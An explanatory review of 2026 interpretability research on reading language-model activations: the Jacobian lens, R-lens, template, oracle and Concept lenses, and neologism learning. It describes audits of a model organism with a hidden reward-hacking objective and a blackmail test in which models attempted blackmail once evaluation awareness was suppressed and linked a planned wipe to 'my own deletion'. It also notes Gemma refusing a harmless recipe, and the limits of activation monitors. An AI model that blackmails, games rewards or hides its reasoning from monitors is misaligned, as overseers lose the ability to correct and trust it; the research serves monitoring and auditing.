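By the end of the year, concern about relying on models' written reasoning had grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can be useful immediately or within 18 months. The team concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't voice and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to Lindsey, the concern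 about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

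## The Jacobian lens and the words a model is ready to say, July 2026

An NLA describes one activation in about 500 tokens, and some of the description is false. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic returned to an output that takes less compute to produce, a ranked list of single tokens. The logit lens had produced such lists since 2020, but it treats the middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the **Jacobian lens** (J-lens), which measures how the later layers transform an activation and corrects for it.

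### From a small change to a list of words

Adding a tiny amount to one entry of an activation h slightly shifts each entry of the final residual-stream vector. The Jacobian is a table of these shifts per unit added, with one column for each entry of h and one row for each entry of the final vector. Multiplying the Jacobian by a change to h gives the resulting change to the final vector, as long as the change to h is small enough for the model to respond in proportion.

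Because attention copies information forwards, a change at one position also affects the final vectors at later positions, and each pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average over all starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J = average of ∂(final vector at t′) / ∂(h at t)

This gives one matrix per layer. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a concept's general effect on what the model says with effects specific to that prompt. In the spider prompt, for example, a little more "spider" raises the score of "8", while in a text about garden pests it would raise the scores of other words. Across such contexts, more "spider" makes the word "spider" more likely at some later point, so this effect should remain after averaging.

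The lens then works like the logit lens, with J in between:

J-lens scores = W J h

As before, this leaves out normalisation. If J left every vector unchanged, the formula would give the logit lens.

In the toy model, the logit lens translated the activation (0.2, 0.9) as "coffee". Suppose now that the later layers swap the two coordinates. A change to the first entry of h then affects only the second entry of the final vector, and the other way round, so J has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying J by h gives (0.9, 0.2), and the scores change completely:

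| Token | Row of W | Logit lens score | J-lens vector | J-lens score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 1) | 0.9 |
| coffee | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (1, 0) | 0.2 |
| hole | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.70 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.84 |

The J-lens returns "black, hole, coffee", which is also the ranking that this model will reach at its last layer.

The fourth column comes from doing the calculation in a different order, by multiplying each row of W by J to carry it back to the middle layer instead of carrying the activation forward to the last layer. This gives each token a **J-lens vector**, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with h. For "hole", the score is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84. The lens therefore also supplies a concept vector for every token in the vocabulary, which researchers can add to an activation, remove from it, or swap for another.

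### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the J-lens vectors overlap, as the rows of W do. To get a less redundant list, Gurnee and colleagues look for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activation:

h ≈ x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₖvₖ, with every weight at least 0

They usually allow at most 25 vectors. The **J-space** is the set of all such sums. The point in this set nearest to h is the J-space component of h, and the rest of h is the remainder.

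An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the sum by adding one vector at a time. In the toy example, it starts with the best match, "black", at a weight of 0.9. This leaves (0.2, 0), which matches "coffee" better than "hole" (0.2 against 0.12), so it adds "coffee" next. "Hole" is left out even though it had the second-highest score. The ranking and the decomposition both work for any direction, including one found by other means. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for instance, uses both to characterise what a direction disposes a model to say.

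In Claude, the J-space component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations at any layer. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at one time, since adding more improves the approximation no more than adding random directions would.

These 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far ranked among the top 25 tokens at any layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them ranked that high once it had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. So "whale" in a readout may show only that the model represents the category, and a reader who takes each word literally will count too many ideas.

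### Swapping the words Claude is about to report

More than 90 percent of the variance lies outside the J-space, so the J-lens vectors could be a by-product that Claude hardly uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping one concept for another. They measured how much of each concept's J-lens vector the activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. In the toy example, swapping "black" and "coffee" turns (0.2, 0.9) into (0.9, 0.2), and "coffee" gets the score of 0.9.

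In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and Claude answered "Soccer". After they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". They repeated this with 14 categories, always choosing a replacement that was not already among Claude's ten most probable answers. The swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88 percent of trials.

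This is less surprising than it sounds, because J-lens vectors are by construction directions that make the model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also made concept vectors without the lens, using the "Tell me about" method from Lindsey's experiments. They split each vector into its J-space component, using 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps:

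| What they swapped | Replacement in the top five answers |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% |

The last row is a control. After a change outside the J-space, later layers could recompute the concept and write it into the J-space, where it would affect the answer. To prevent this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every position and layer. The remaining 5 percent then disappeared, so even that small effect had gone through the J-space.

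They found the same pattern when they planted thoughts, as in the "lightning" experiment. The J-space component of a concept vector led Claude to report the concept nearly as often as the J-lens vector did. The rest of the concept vector rarely did, even at several times the strength, and clamping removed nearly all of the effect it had. The planted vector made Claude write "lightning" only where it had to name the thought, not elsewhere in its answer. This supports the claim that J-lens vectors represent something Claude could say if asked, and don't simply force a word into the output.

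### Swapping steps that Claude never says

Both experiments end with Claude naming the concept that the researchers inserted, which is what the vectors were built to make it do. Swapping "spider" for "ant" is a harder test, because the answer changes to "6", which is neither of the swapped words. Writing in rhyme provides another harder test. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before Claude had begun the second line, which then ended in "coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so Claude must have used the planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it.

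Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of this depends on the J-space by building vectors for unspoken steps without the lens. For "China", for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average for other concepts. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space components of these vectors produced the expected new answer 61 percent of the time, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60 percent). Swapping the remainder of each vector, which held about 85 to 90 percent of the variance, produced the expected answer 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent when the J-space was clamped.

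Replacing one word can also change the answers to several different questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's activations for four questions. Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. In a wider set of 192 such swaps, though, only 76 succeeded. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, and swaps between number words never worked. Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

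At Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He considers a simpler explanation for the two-step results. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals and arrive at "Paris" in one step, without working out "France" first. Swapping "France" would then work only because its vector overlaps with the one for "Paris".

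In Claude, swaps of the intermediate step typically took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against the simpler explanation. But when Nanda's team replicated the core results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The simpler explanation may therefore hold for some questions in some models, though it is hard to see how it could account for the rhyme.

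### Comparison with the earlier lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit and tuned lenses on six kinds of prompt, each requiring a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens ranked this word near the top. The J-lens did best on all six, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and on passages that hint at a concept, but large on arithmetic, rhymes, misspellings and questions in other languages.

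The three lenses gave different results on a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. In successive layers, the J-lens returned "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but gave fragments such as "vah" before that. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network and never ranked "Mars" first. It is trained to predict the final output, so one would expect it to skip the intermediate step.

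In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its vector b, which is the same for every input. The lens was therefore improving its predictions there without using the activation. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best of the three at every layer, and the J-lens predicted it worst. Gurnee and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, because the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that reveal the steps leading to it.

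On two-step questions, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate word changed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swaps along J-lens vectors also succeeded more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three Claude models tested.

A J-lens averaged over only 10 prompts, instead of 1,000, still beat the other two lenses. Once the matrix is computed, reading an activation takes one extra matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in later layers, where it shows much of the same content as the J-lens.

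### Why an average of small effects should reveal a concept

Nanda explains the lens's success with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball", "Chicago" and other facts before later words determine which of them it will need. Many parts of the network may need "basketball" later, so storing it in one consistent direction that all of them can read is efficient. One later use is to output the word itself, so the direction that makes the word more likely later on should roughly match the direction in which the model stores the concept.

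This also explains why later positions matter. "Basketball" is seldom the next word after "Jordan", but it is quite likely to appear soon after. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that measure only the effect on the same position are just slightly better than the logit lens.

The tuned lens resembles a regression, so it also picks up what later layers will compute from "basketball". A Jacobian measures the effect of slightly increasing "basketball" in the activation, by too little to trigger new computations. Nanda therefore expects the Jacobian lens to stay closer to what the activation contains now.

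In August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, showed that the two approaches are more closely related than this suggests. Let f(h) be the final vector that one can expect after h, averaged over present and later positions. The straight-line prediction of f(h) with the smallest squared error has the slope

Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If h has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), a theorem by Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian of f equals this slope. The two can differ for other distributions. For example, f(x) = x³ has slope 3x² at each point. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If x can only be −1 or 1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

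For Gaussian activations, the J-lens would thus be the best linear predictor of the model's average future output. Nanda's distinction between the J-lens and regression can still hold even if the activations are close to Gaussian, because the theorem assumes that the future output depends only on h. In a transformer, it also depends on the rest of the context. A regression can reflect anything in the context that tends to occur with h, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of changing h while the earlier context stays fixed.

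Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to the average, and found that a small fraction dominated in Qwen3-8B. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, which mostly concerns the next token. Others involved a few special positions that influence many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 20 percent of pairs raised the average number of places where the right intermediate word ranked in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1, but didn't help on two-step questions. Keeping only the strongest 1 percent made the average worse than using all pairs.

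### Early layers and the R-lens

In about the first third of Claude's layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether these layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words or whether the lens fails to find what is there. Yan and colleagues' analysis suggests that the lens is failing. In layers further from the end of the network, a linear approximation of the remaining layers is less accurate, and treating the activations as Gaussian introduces a larger error.

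*R-Lens* gives more direct evidence. The researchers suspected that errors build up as the Jacobian calculation works backwards through the layers, so they simplified it. The simplified version treats the number each vector is divided by during normalisation as a constant, replaces the curved response of the MLP units with a straight line, and splits credit equally between any two signals that the model multiplies together. These changes don't affect the model's output.

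With these changes, the R-lens found concepts in much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at the token "sushi" in layer 2 instead of layer 14. At "Jordan", "basketball" appeared in layer 4 instead of layer 20. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The J-lens usually finds these concepts too, but in later layers, so the R-lens is more useful for tracing when a concept appears than for detecting whether it is present.

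The researchers also removed each lens's vector for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models they tried, accuracy fell most when they removed the R-lens vector. But they removed the vectors near the end of the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the model uses "Japan" in layer 2 at "sushi", where the word might reflect only a close association between sushi and Japan.

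The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight open models, with each lens averaged over 25 prompts. It is less clear how well the original J-lens works in small models. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, while *JLence* describes a reproduction on a Mac with Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

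### Clues for an audit

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model organism that exploits supposed biases of reward models. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 tokens, even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the model organism. Nanda is very impressed by this but adds the usual caution that narrow training may keep its topic constantly active in a model organism.

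They also returned to the blackmail test, in which Sonnet 4.5 had never attempted blackmail. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

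Nanda has doubts about experiments like this one, where the model writes a long text after the intervention. Removing the vector for a word may just stop Claude from writing that word, and whether Claude has written "this is a test" affects everything it writes afterwards. So the result doesn't separate the effect of a silent suspicion from the effect of a missing sentence. Nanda still expects some real effect, because without the intervention Claude didn't attempt blackmail even in runs where it never mentioned a test. The two-step experiments avoid this confusion between the two effects because they measure only the next token.

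Nanda would use the J-lens in an audit to suggest explanations, and expects many false positives, both from errors in the lens and from people misreading the words. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' results show how misreading can happen. They had Claude copy an unrelated sentence after a prompt that mentioned a concept. The mention alone made the concept appear in the lens almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. An instruction *not* to think about the concept had about the same effect as the mention. So if "blackmail" appears while a model reads about blackmail, that is weak evidence of what the model intends.

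### What the lens leaves out

A readout without suspicious words isn't reassuring either, because much of Claude's computation bypasses the J-space, including what it uses to continue a Spanish passage or break lines at the right column. To see how far this extends, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except any that matched a word Claude was about to write. Claude still answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and its translations and summaries became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working.

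A harmful behaviour that a model has practised often enough might also not need the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which computations will use it, so they don't think monitoring it is enough for safety. The "global workspace" in their title comes from a theory of human consciousness. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) discusses how far that comparison holds.

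Even in the layers where the lens works best, some positions give lists that nobody can interpret. The cause could be noise from the averaging, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that readers fail to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. A reader can't tell from a list containing "dog", "man" and "bite" who bit whom. When an activation represents a prompt injection (an attack hidden in the text a model reads), the lens lists "prompt" and "injection" separately, and the reader has to connect them. "Blackmail" is not a single token for Claude, so it appears only as "black".

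The tokenizer therefore limits which concepts the J-lens can identify. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases, and in Nanda's replication, tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same concept, but the J-lens would have no token for it.

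## Concepts that no single token names

Concepts often appear as only part of their name, as when "blackmail" appears as "black". When Llama-3.1-8B reads a prompt asking for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, it has to identify a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) found that the J-lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24, but that token would also fit "black coffee".

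The J-lens can't directly compute a vector for the whole phrase "black hole". The model outputs "hole" only after "black", so measuring how an activation affects the phrase would require sampling text first. Averaging the vectors for the two tokens loses their order. In the toy model, the J-lens vectors for "black" and "hole" are (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.3, 0.9), which is also the average for "hole black".

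### A longer list of words

An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the **template lens**, which needs no gradients. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The target model reads the passages, and the average of its activations at the last position is μ_w. The vector for the word is then

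t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all words, Σ measures how widely activations vary in each direction, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the average before "blackmail" differs from the overall average by (2, 1), and activations have a variance of 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Ignoring λ, t is (0.5, 1). The first difference is larger but counts for less because activations vary more in that direction. If activations were Gaussian, t would also approximate the word's J-lens vector, by the theorem that links the J-lens to regression.

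On the blackmail emails, the template lens returned "blackmail", and on a question about photosynthesis it returned the whole word, where the J-lens returned only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the template lens's vector for "Tchaikovsky" with its vector for "Beethoven" changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" did not. Over 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate word, the J-lens did much worse as the word got longer, while the template lens did about equally well for words of one to four tokens.

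But like the tuned lens, the template lens predicts what comes next and sometimes skips to the answer. Some words also rank near the top in many transcripts where they seem irrelevant, so the researchers filter them out. Someone still has to choose the list in advance, which is impractical for longer phrases.

### Phrases that nobody listed

The **oracle lens**, from the same appendix, works without the list. Gurnee and colleagues first trained a reconstructor to turn any phrase into a vector like those of the template lens. They then trained a second model, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the oracle when a weighted sum of the phrases' vectors, with no negative weights, came close to the activation. Unlike an activation oracle, the oracle lens doesn't answer questions.

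This resembles an NLA, except that the reconstructor stays frozen while the oracle trains, so the two models can't develop a private code. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this makes the oracle lens less likely to confabulate than an NLA. The oracle lens also recovers much less of the activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance after the activations were rescaled so that every direction varied equally.

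The phrases can show how concepts relate, which a list of tokens can't. At the sign-off of one of the blackmail emails, the phrases included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". At the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from there, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago", so the phrase was not a prediction of the next words. But the activation might have encoded only the planned wipe, and the oracle itself might have equated that with deletion.

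### Concept Lens

Gong, Huang and Wang wanted to read phrases without a fixed list or a newly trained model. (The purple broccoli experiments were by a different Gong.) Their method, **Concept Lens**, starts from a token lens and works in four steps:

1. **Propose phrases.** Take possible first tokens from the top 100 on the lens's list. Show the target model the original prompt, followed by a statement that it will think of a concept, and begin the concept with one of these tokens. The model completes it, using at most four tokens in all. Keep up to 25 phrases per layer.
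2. **Derive a vector for each phrase.** Insert the phrase into a fixed carrier prompt, which tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Record the activations during the sentence about Paris, subtract their averages for other concepts, and combine them into one vector, c.
3. **Carry the vector to the layer being read.** The vector c comes from one fixed layer, so find a vector v at the new layer that would have the same effect on the output.
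4. **Rank the phrases.** Compare each phrase's effect on the output with that of the original activation. Score ordinary tokens on the same scale, so that phrases and tokens compete in one list.

The second step relies on Gurnee and colleagues' earlier finding, made with the J-lens, that a concept mentioned in the prompt stays readable while the model processes unrelated text. Only the phrase changes between carrier prompts, so whatever is left after subtracting the averages should come from the phrase.

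For the third step, let J₁ be the J-lens matrix at the carrier's layer and J₂ the one at the layer being read. The method chooses the v that minimises

‖J₂v − J₁c‖² + λ‖v‖²

The first term makes the two effects match. The second prevents v from becoming very large to reproduce some small part of the effect.

Gong and colleagues tested the derived vectors on 500 words that are single tokens and so already have J-lens vectors. They split each word in two, for instance "airport" into "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the pieces. In the five models, the J-lens vector closest to the derived one, out of the 500, belonged to the original word 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the time. The first piece's vector, or the average of both pieces' vectors, matched the original word at most 66.8 percent of the time.

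This shows that the method works on a word split into pieces, but the model has seen "airport" as a unit many times. A smaller test is closer to the problem of black holes and black coffee. It used 37 pairs of concepts that share a first token, with a separate prompt implying each concept. Depending on the model, the method picked the right concept for both prompts in 19 to 26 of the pairs. Guessing would get about nine, so the method is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

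Preparing Concept Lens takes very little compute. Gong and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen3.6-27B, leaving out the cost of the J-lens itself:

| Method | Where the phrases come from | Layers | Preparation in GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template lens | A list fixed in advance | 52 | 20–30, plus $1,500–2,000 to generate passages |
| Oracle lens | A trained model | 1 | 2,000–4,000 (estimate) |
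| Concept Lens | The target model itself | 52 | 0.05–0.1 |

Concept Lens does more of its computation when it reads a prompt. It takes about four seconds to read all 52 layers, while the template lens takes about half a second.

### Finding the phrase is harder than scoring it

For the main test, Gong and colleagues wrote 2,400 fill-in prompts that each implied a concept of two to four tokens without naming it. They counted a prompt as a success if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a wide middle band. Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens succeeded on an average of 36.6 percent of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens, the version that works better in early layers. The template lens averaged 21.7 percent.

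Counting a success at any layer is lenient, but randomly shuffling the lists gave a success rate below 0.1 percent. The template lens did badly mainly because its list contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts, even after Gong and colleagues had extended it to 38,400 entries.

Concept Lens has a similar problem, because it can't rank a phrase that it never proposes. With the R-lens, the results were, in percent of prompts:

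| Model | Concept proposed | Concept in the top ten | In the top ten when researchers supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6 | 61.9 | 95.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8 | 52.6 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6 | 55.7 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0 | 40.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5 | 61.8 | 81.8 |

When the method proposed the right concept in Llama-3.1-8B, it almost always ranked that concept highly. Scoring errors were more common in Llama-3.3-70B, but even there, more failures occurred because the method never proposed the right concept. Given the right first token, the models completed the phrase correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. So the main difficulty is getting that token from the lens and not dropping the phrase during the search.

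The success rate also depends on the form of the prompt. Gong and colleagues reworded some of the prompts as questions or instructions and asked for only the answer. The J-lens version then succeeded on at most about 4 percent of these prompts in Qwen3-14B, but still on 43 to 56 percent in Gemma-3-12B. The researchers suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept with such prompts.

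A direct comparison between Concept Lens and the oracle lens is largely inconclusive. The oracle lens is publicly available for only one layer, just before the layers where Concept Lens works well. At that layer, the oracle lens mentioned the concept in 2.2 percent of cases, and Concept Lens with the R-lens returned it in 2.8 percent.

### How much comes from the prompt

The model that proposes phrases sees the original prompt, so it could guess "black hole" from a description of gravity that traps light, as a person would. To measure how much this helps, Gong and colleagues removed the first-token clue and let the model propose phrases from the prompt alone. The average success rate fell from 54.5 to about 47 percent, and in Qwen3.6-27B it rose from 40.3 to 52.8 percent. So on these prompts, most of the right candidates can come from the text without the activation.

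The activation still affects the ranking. Gong and colleagues paired prompts that asked the same kind of question about different concepts, kept the candidates and their vectors fixed, and replaced one prompt's activation with the other's. This reduced the share of prompts with the right concept in the top ten from 60 to 87 percent, depending on the model, down to 1 to 10 percent.

This rules out a ranking based only on which phrases sound plausible. It doesn't show that the activation provides information beyond the text, because the paired prompts also differ in what they say. A better test ranks the same candidates by the probability the model assigns them as text. When the right phrase was among the candidates, this text-only ranking put it in the top ten about 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 90 percent for Concept Lens. In the three largest models, the difference was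 two to four percentage points, and Concept Lens could use its best layer while the text-only ranking was scored on a single attempt.

Llama-3.1-8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one of which contradicted itself. Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. This suggests that the model's activations represented a contradiction that its answer didn't mention. However, the proposer's input included the puzzle, so it could have generated the contradiction label from the text. The evidence is therefore the change in ranking.

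Using the prompt is reasonable if the aim is to find out when a model represents a concept that the text implies. It is a bigger limitation in an audit, where the concept may be a hidden objective and the prompt contains no hint of it. The proposer would then depend on the first-token clue and would probably complete it to fit the prompt.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the derived vectors affect answers. They removed the vector for the concept that a prompt implied and added the vector for its paired concept. The paired concept's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials, and in 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials the original answer also dropped out. Random vectors produced both changes in at most 1.6 percent of trials, and template vectors in at most 9.8 percent.

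The researchers chose both concepts for these swaps, so the results are evidence for the vectors but not for any particular lens reading. Nanda's concern about J-lens swaps also applies, since a vector derived from "black hole" might also partly encode "event horizon".

### When there may be no word at all

All of these methods return words that people already use. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that these words may not fit a model's concepts. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised the best human players. Whatever general idea lay behind the move has no human name. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters,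 so people can sometimes learn a concept they had no word for.

A familiar word can also hide differences between a network's concept and a person's. OpenAI found a neuron that tracked the sentiment of texts fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues point out that this name makes it easy for people to assume that the network's concept is the same as theirs. They would give it a new name to remind people that the differences have yet to be found. The vector for "CEO" that ranked pinstripes highest shows why such differences could matter.

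Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough if the description is long enough, but argue that such descriptions would be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words in a conversation that returns to the same concept many times. It is a weaker argument against translating activations into ordinary language, because a long description might still be accurate. Length is still a problem for an NLA, though, because its descriptions have limited room.

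### Teaching a model a new word

To create a new word, Hewitt and colleagues add one token to the vocabulary and freeze the rest of the model. They put the token into requests such as "Give me a ~new answer" and pair each request with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They then train the token's starting vector to make the first response more probable relative to the second. The model behaves exactly as before unless a user types the new word.

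They first taught Gemma, a language model, new words for concepts people already had, such as varied responses. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, but the new word made its guesses much more varied. They also made a word for Gemma's own idea of a good response. They had Gemma score several of its responses to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. When asked for "extremely" good responses in this sense, Gemma wrote ones that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.2 when the request was for "extremely not" good responses, although training had never used the word with "not". When a request for a tiramisu recipe asked for an "extremely not" good response, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest.

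A word like this lets people use the model's concept before they understand it. To learn what the word means, they can ask the model, as Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. This resembles SelfIE, except that the vector is trained on examples, so the researchers know what behaviour it should produce.

They taught Gemma-3-4B seven words, for example for flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers, and asked for definitions and synonyms. To test a definition, they put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how much of the behaviour it reproduced:

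score = (result with definition − ordinary result) ÷ (result in training examples − ordinary result)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer, one of Gemma's synonyms, brought the average down to 7.0, so "statement" scores (7.0 − 42.9) ÷ (1.2 − 42.9), or 86 percent. Other results, in percent:

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
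| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, then, a paragraph of ordinary words reproduced most of the new word's effect, while a single ordinary word reproduced much less.

To produce the long definitions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, turned the answers into one instruction. Each question also asked Gemma for an answer of the relevant kind, so Gemini had examples of the behaviour as well as Gemma's description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini drew on these examples in the case of "like", which Gemma used often in its replies.

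A high score also doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. The word for wrong answers was trained on examples containing errors, but its definition contained instructions to be unhelpful, write random characters or leave sentences unfinished. Such answers are also wrong, which helps explain the score of 127 percent.

One of Gemma's lists of synonyms for the single-sentence word included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences, and the median for a separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the right effect on models but look unrelated to human readers. The reply that listed "lack" also included an invented explanation that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

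Other synonyms may reflect how training began more than the learned concept. Each new word's vector started as a copy of an existing word's vector. The word for short answers started as "accurate" and got the synonyms "exact" and "precise", and the word for frequent use of "like" started as "single" and got "solitary" and "lone". Training each word again from several different starting points would show which synonyms belong to the learned concept.

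All seven concepts already had simple English descriptions, so these tests can't show whether a model could define a concept that people have no words for. A further experiment came closer, using a new word for responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference answer is. The word produced such responses 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when Gemma saw five examples in the prompt. Gemma evidently learned to use the concept, but a person would still need a description or enough examples to understand it.

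## False statements in the descriptions and attempts to reduce them

Gemma's explanation that its new word was Ancient Greek is a confabulation, a fluent claim with no basis in what the model was describing. NLA descriptions contain many confabulations. For the couplet about the carrot, the Opus 4.6 NLA mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", but anyone who reads the prompt can see that the line isn't there. The descriptions also mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit", which readers can't check against the prompt.

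### How often the descriptions are wrong

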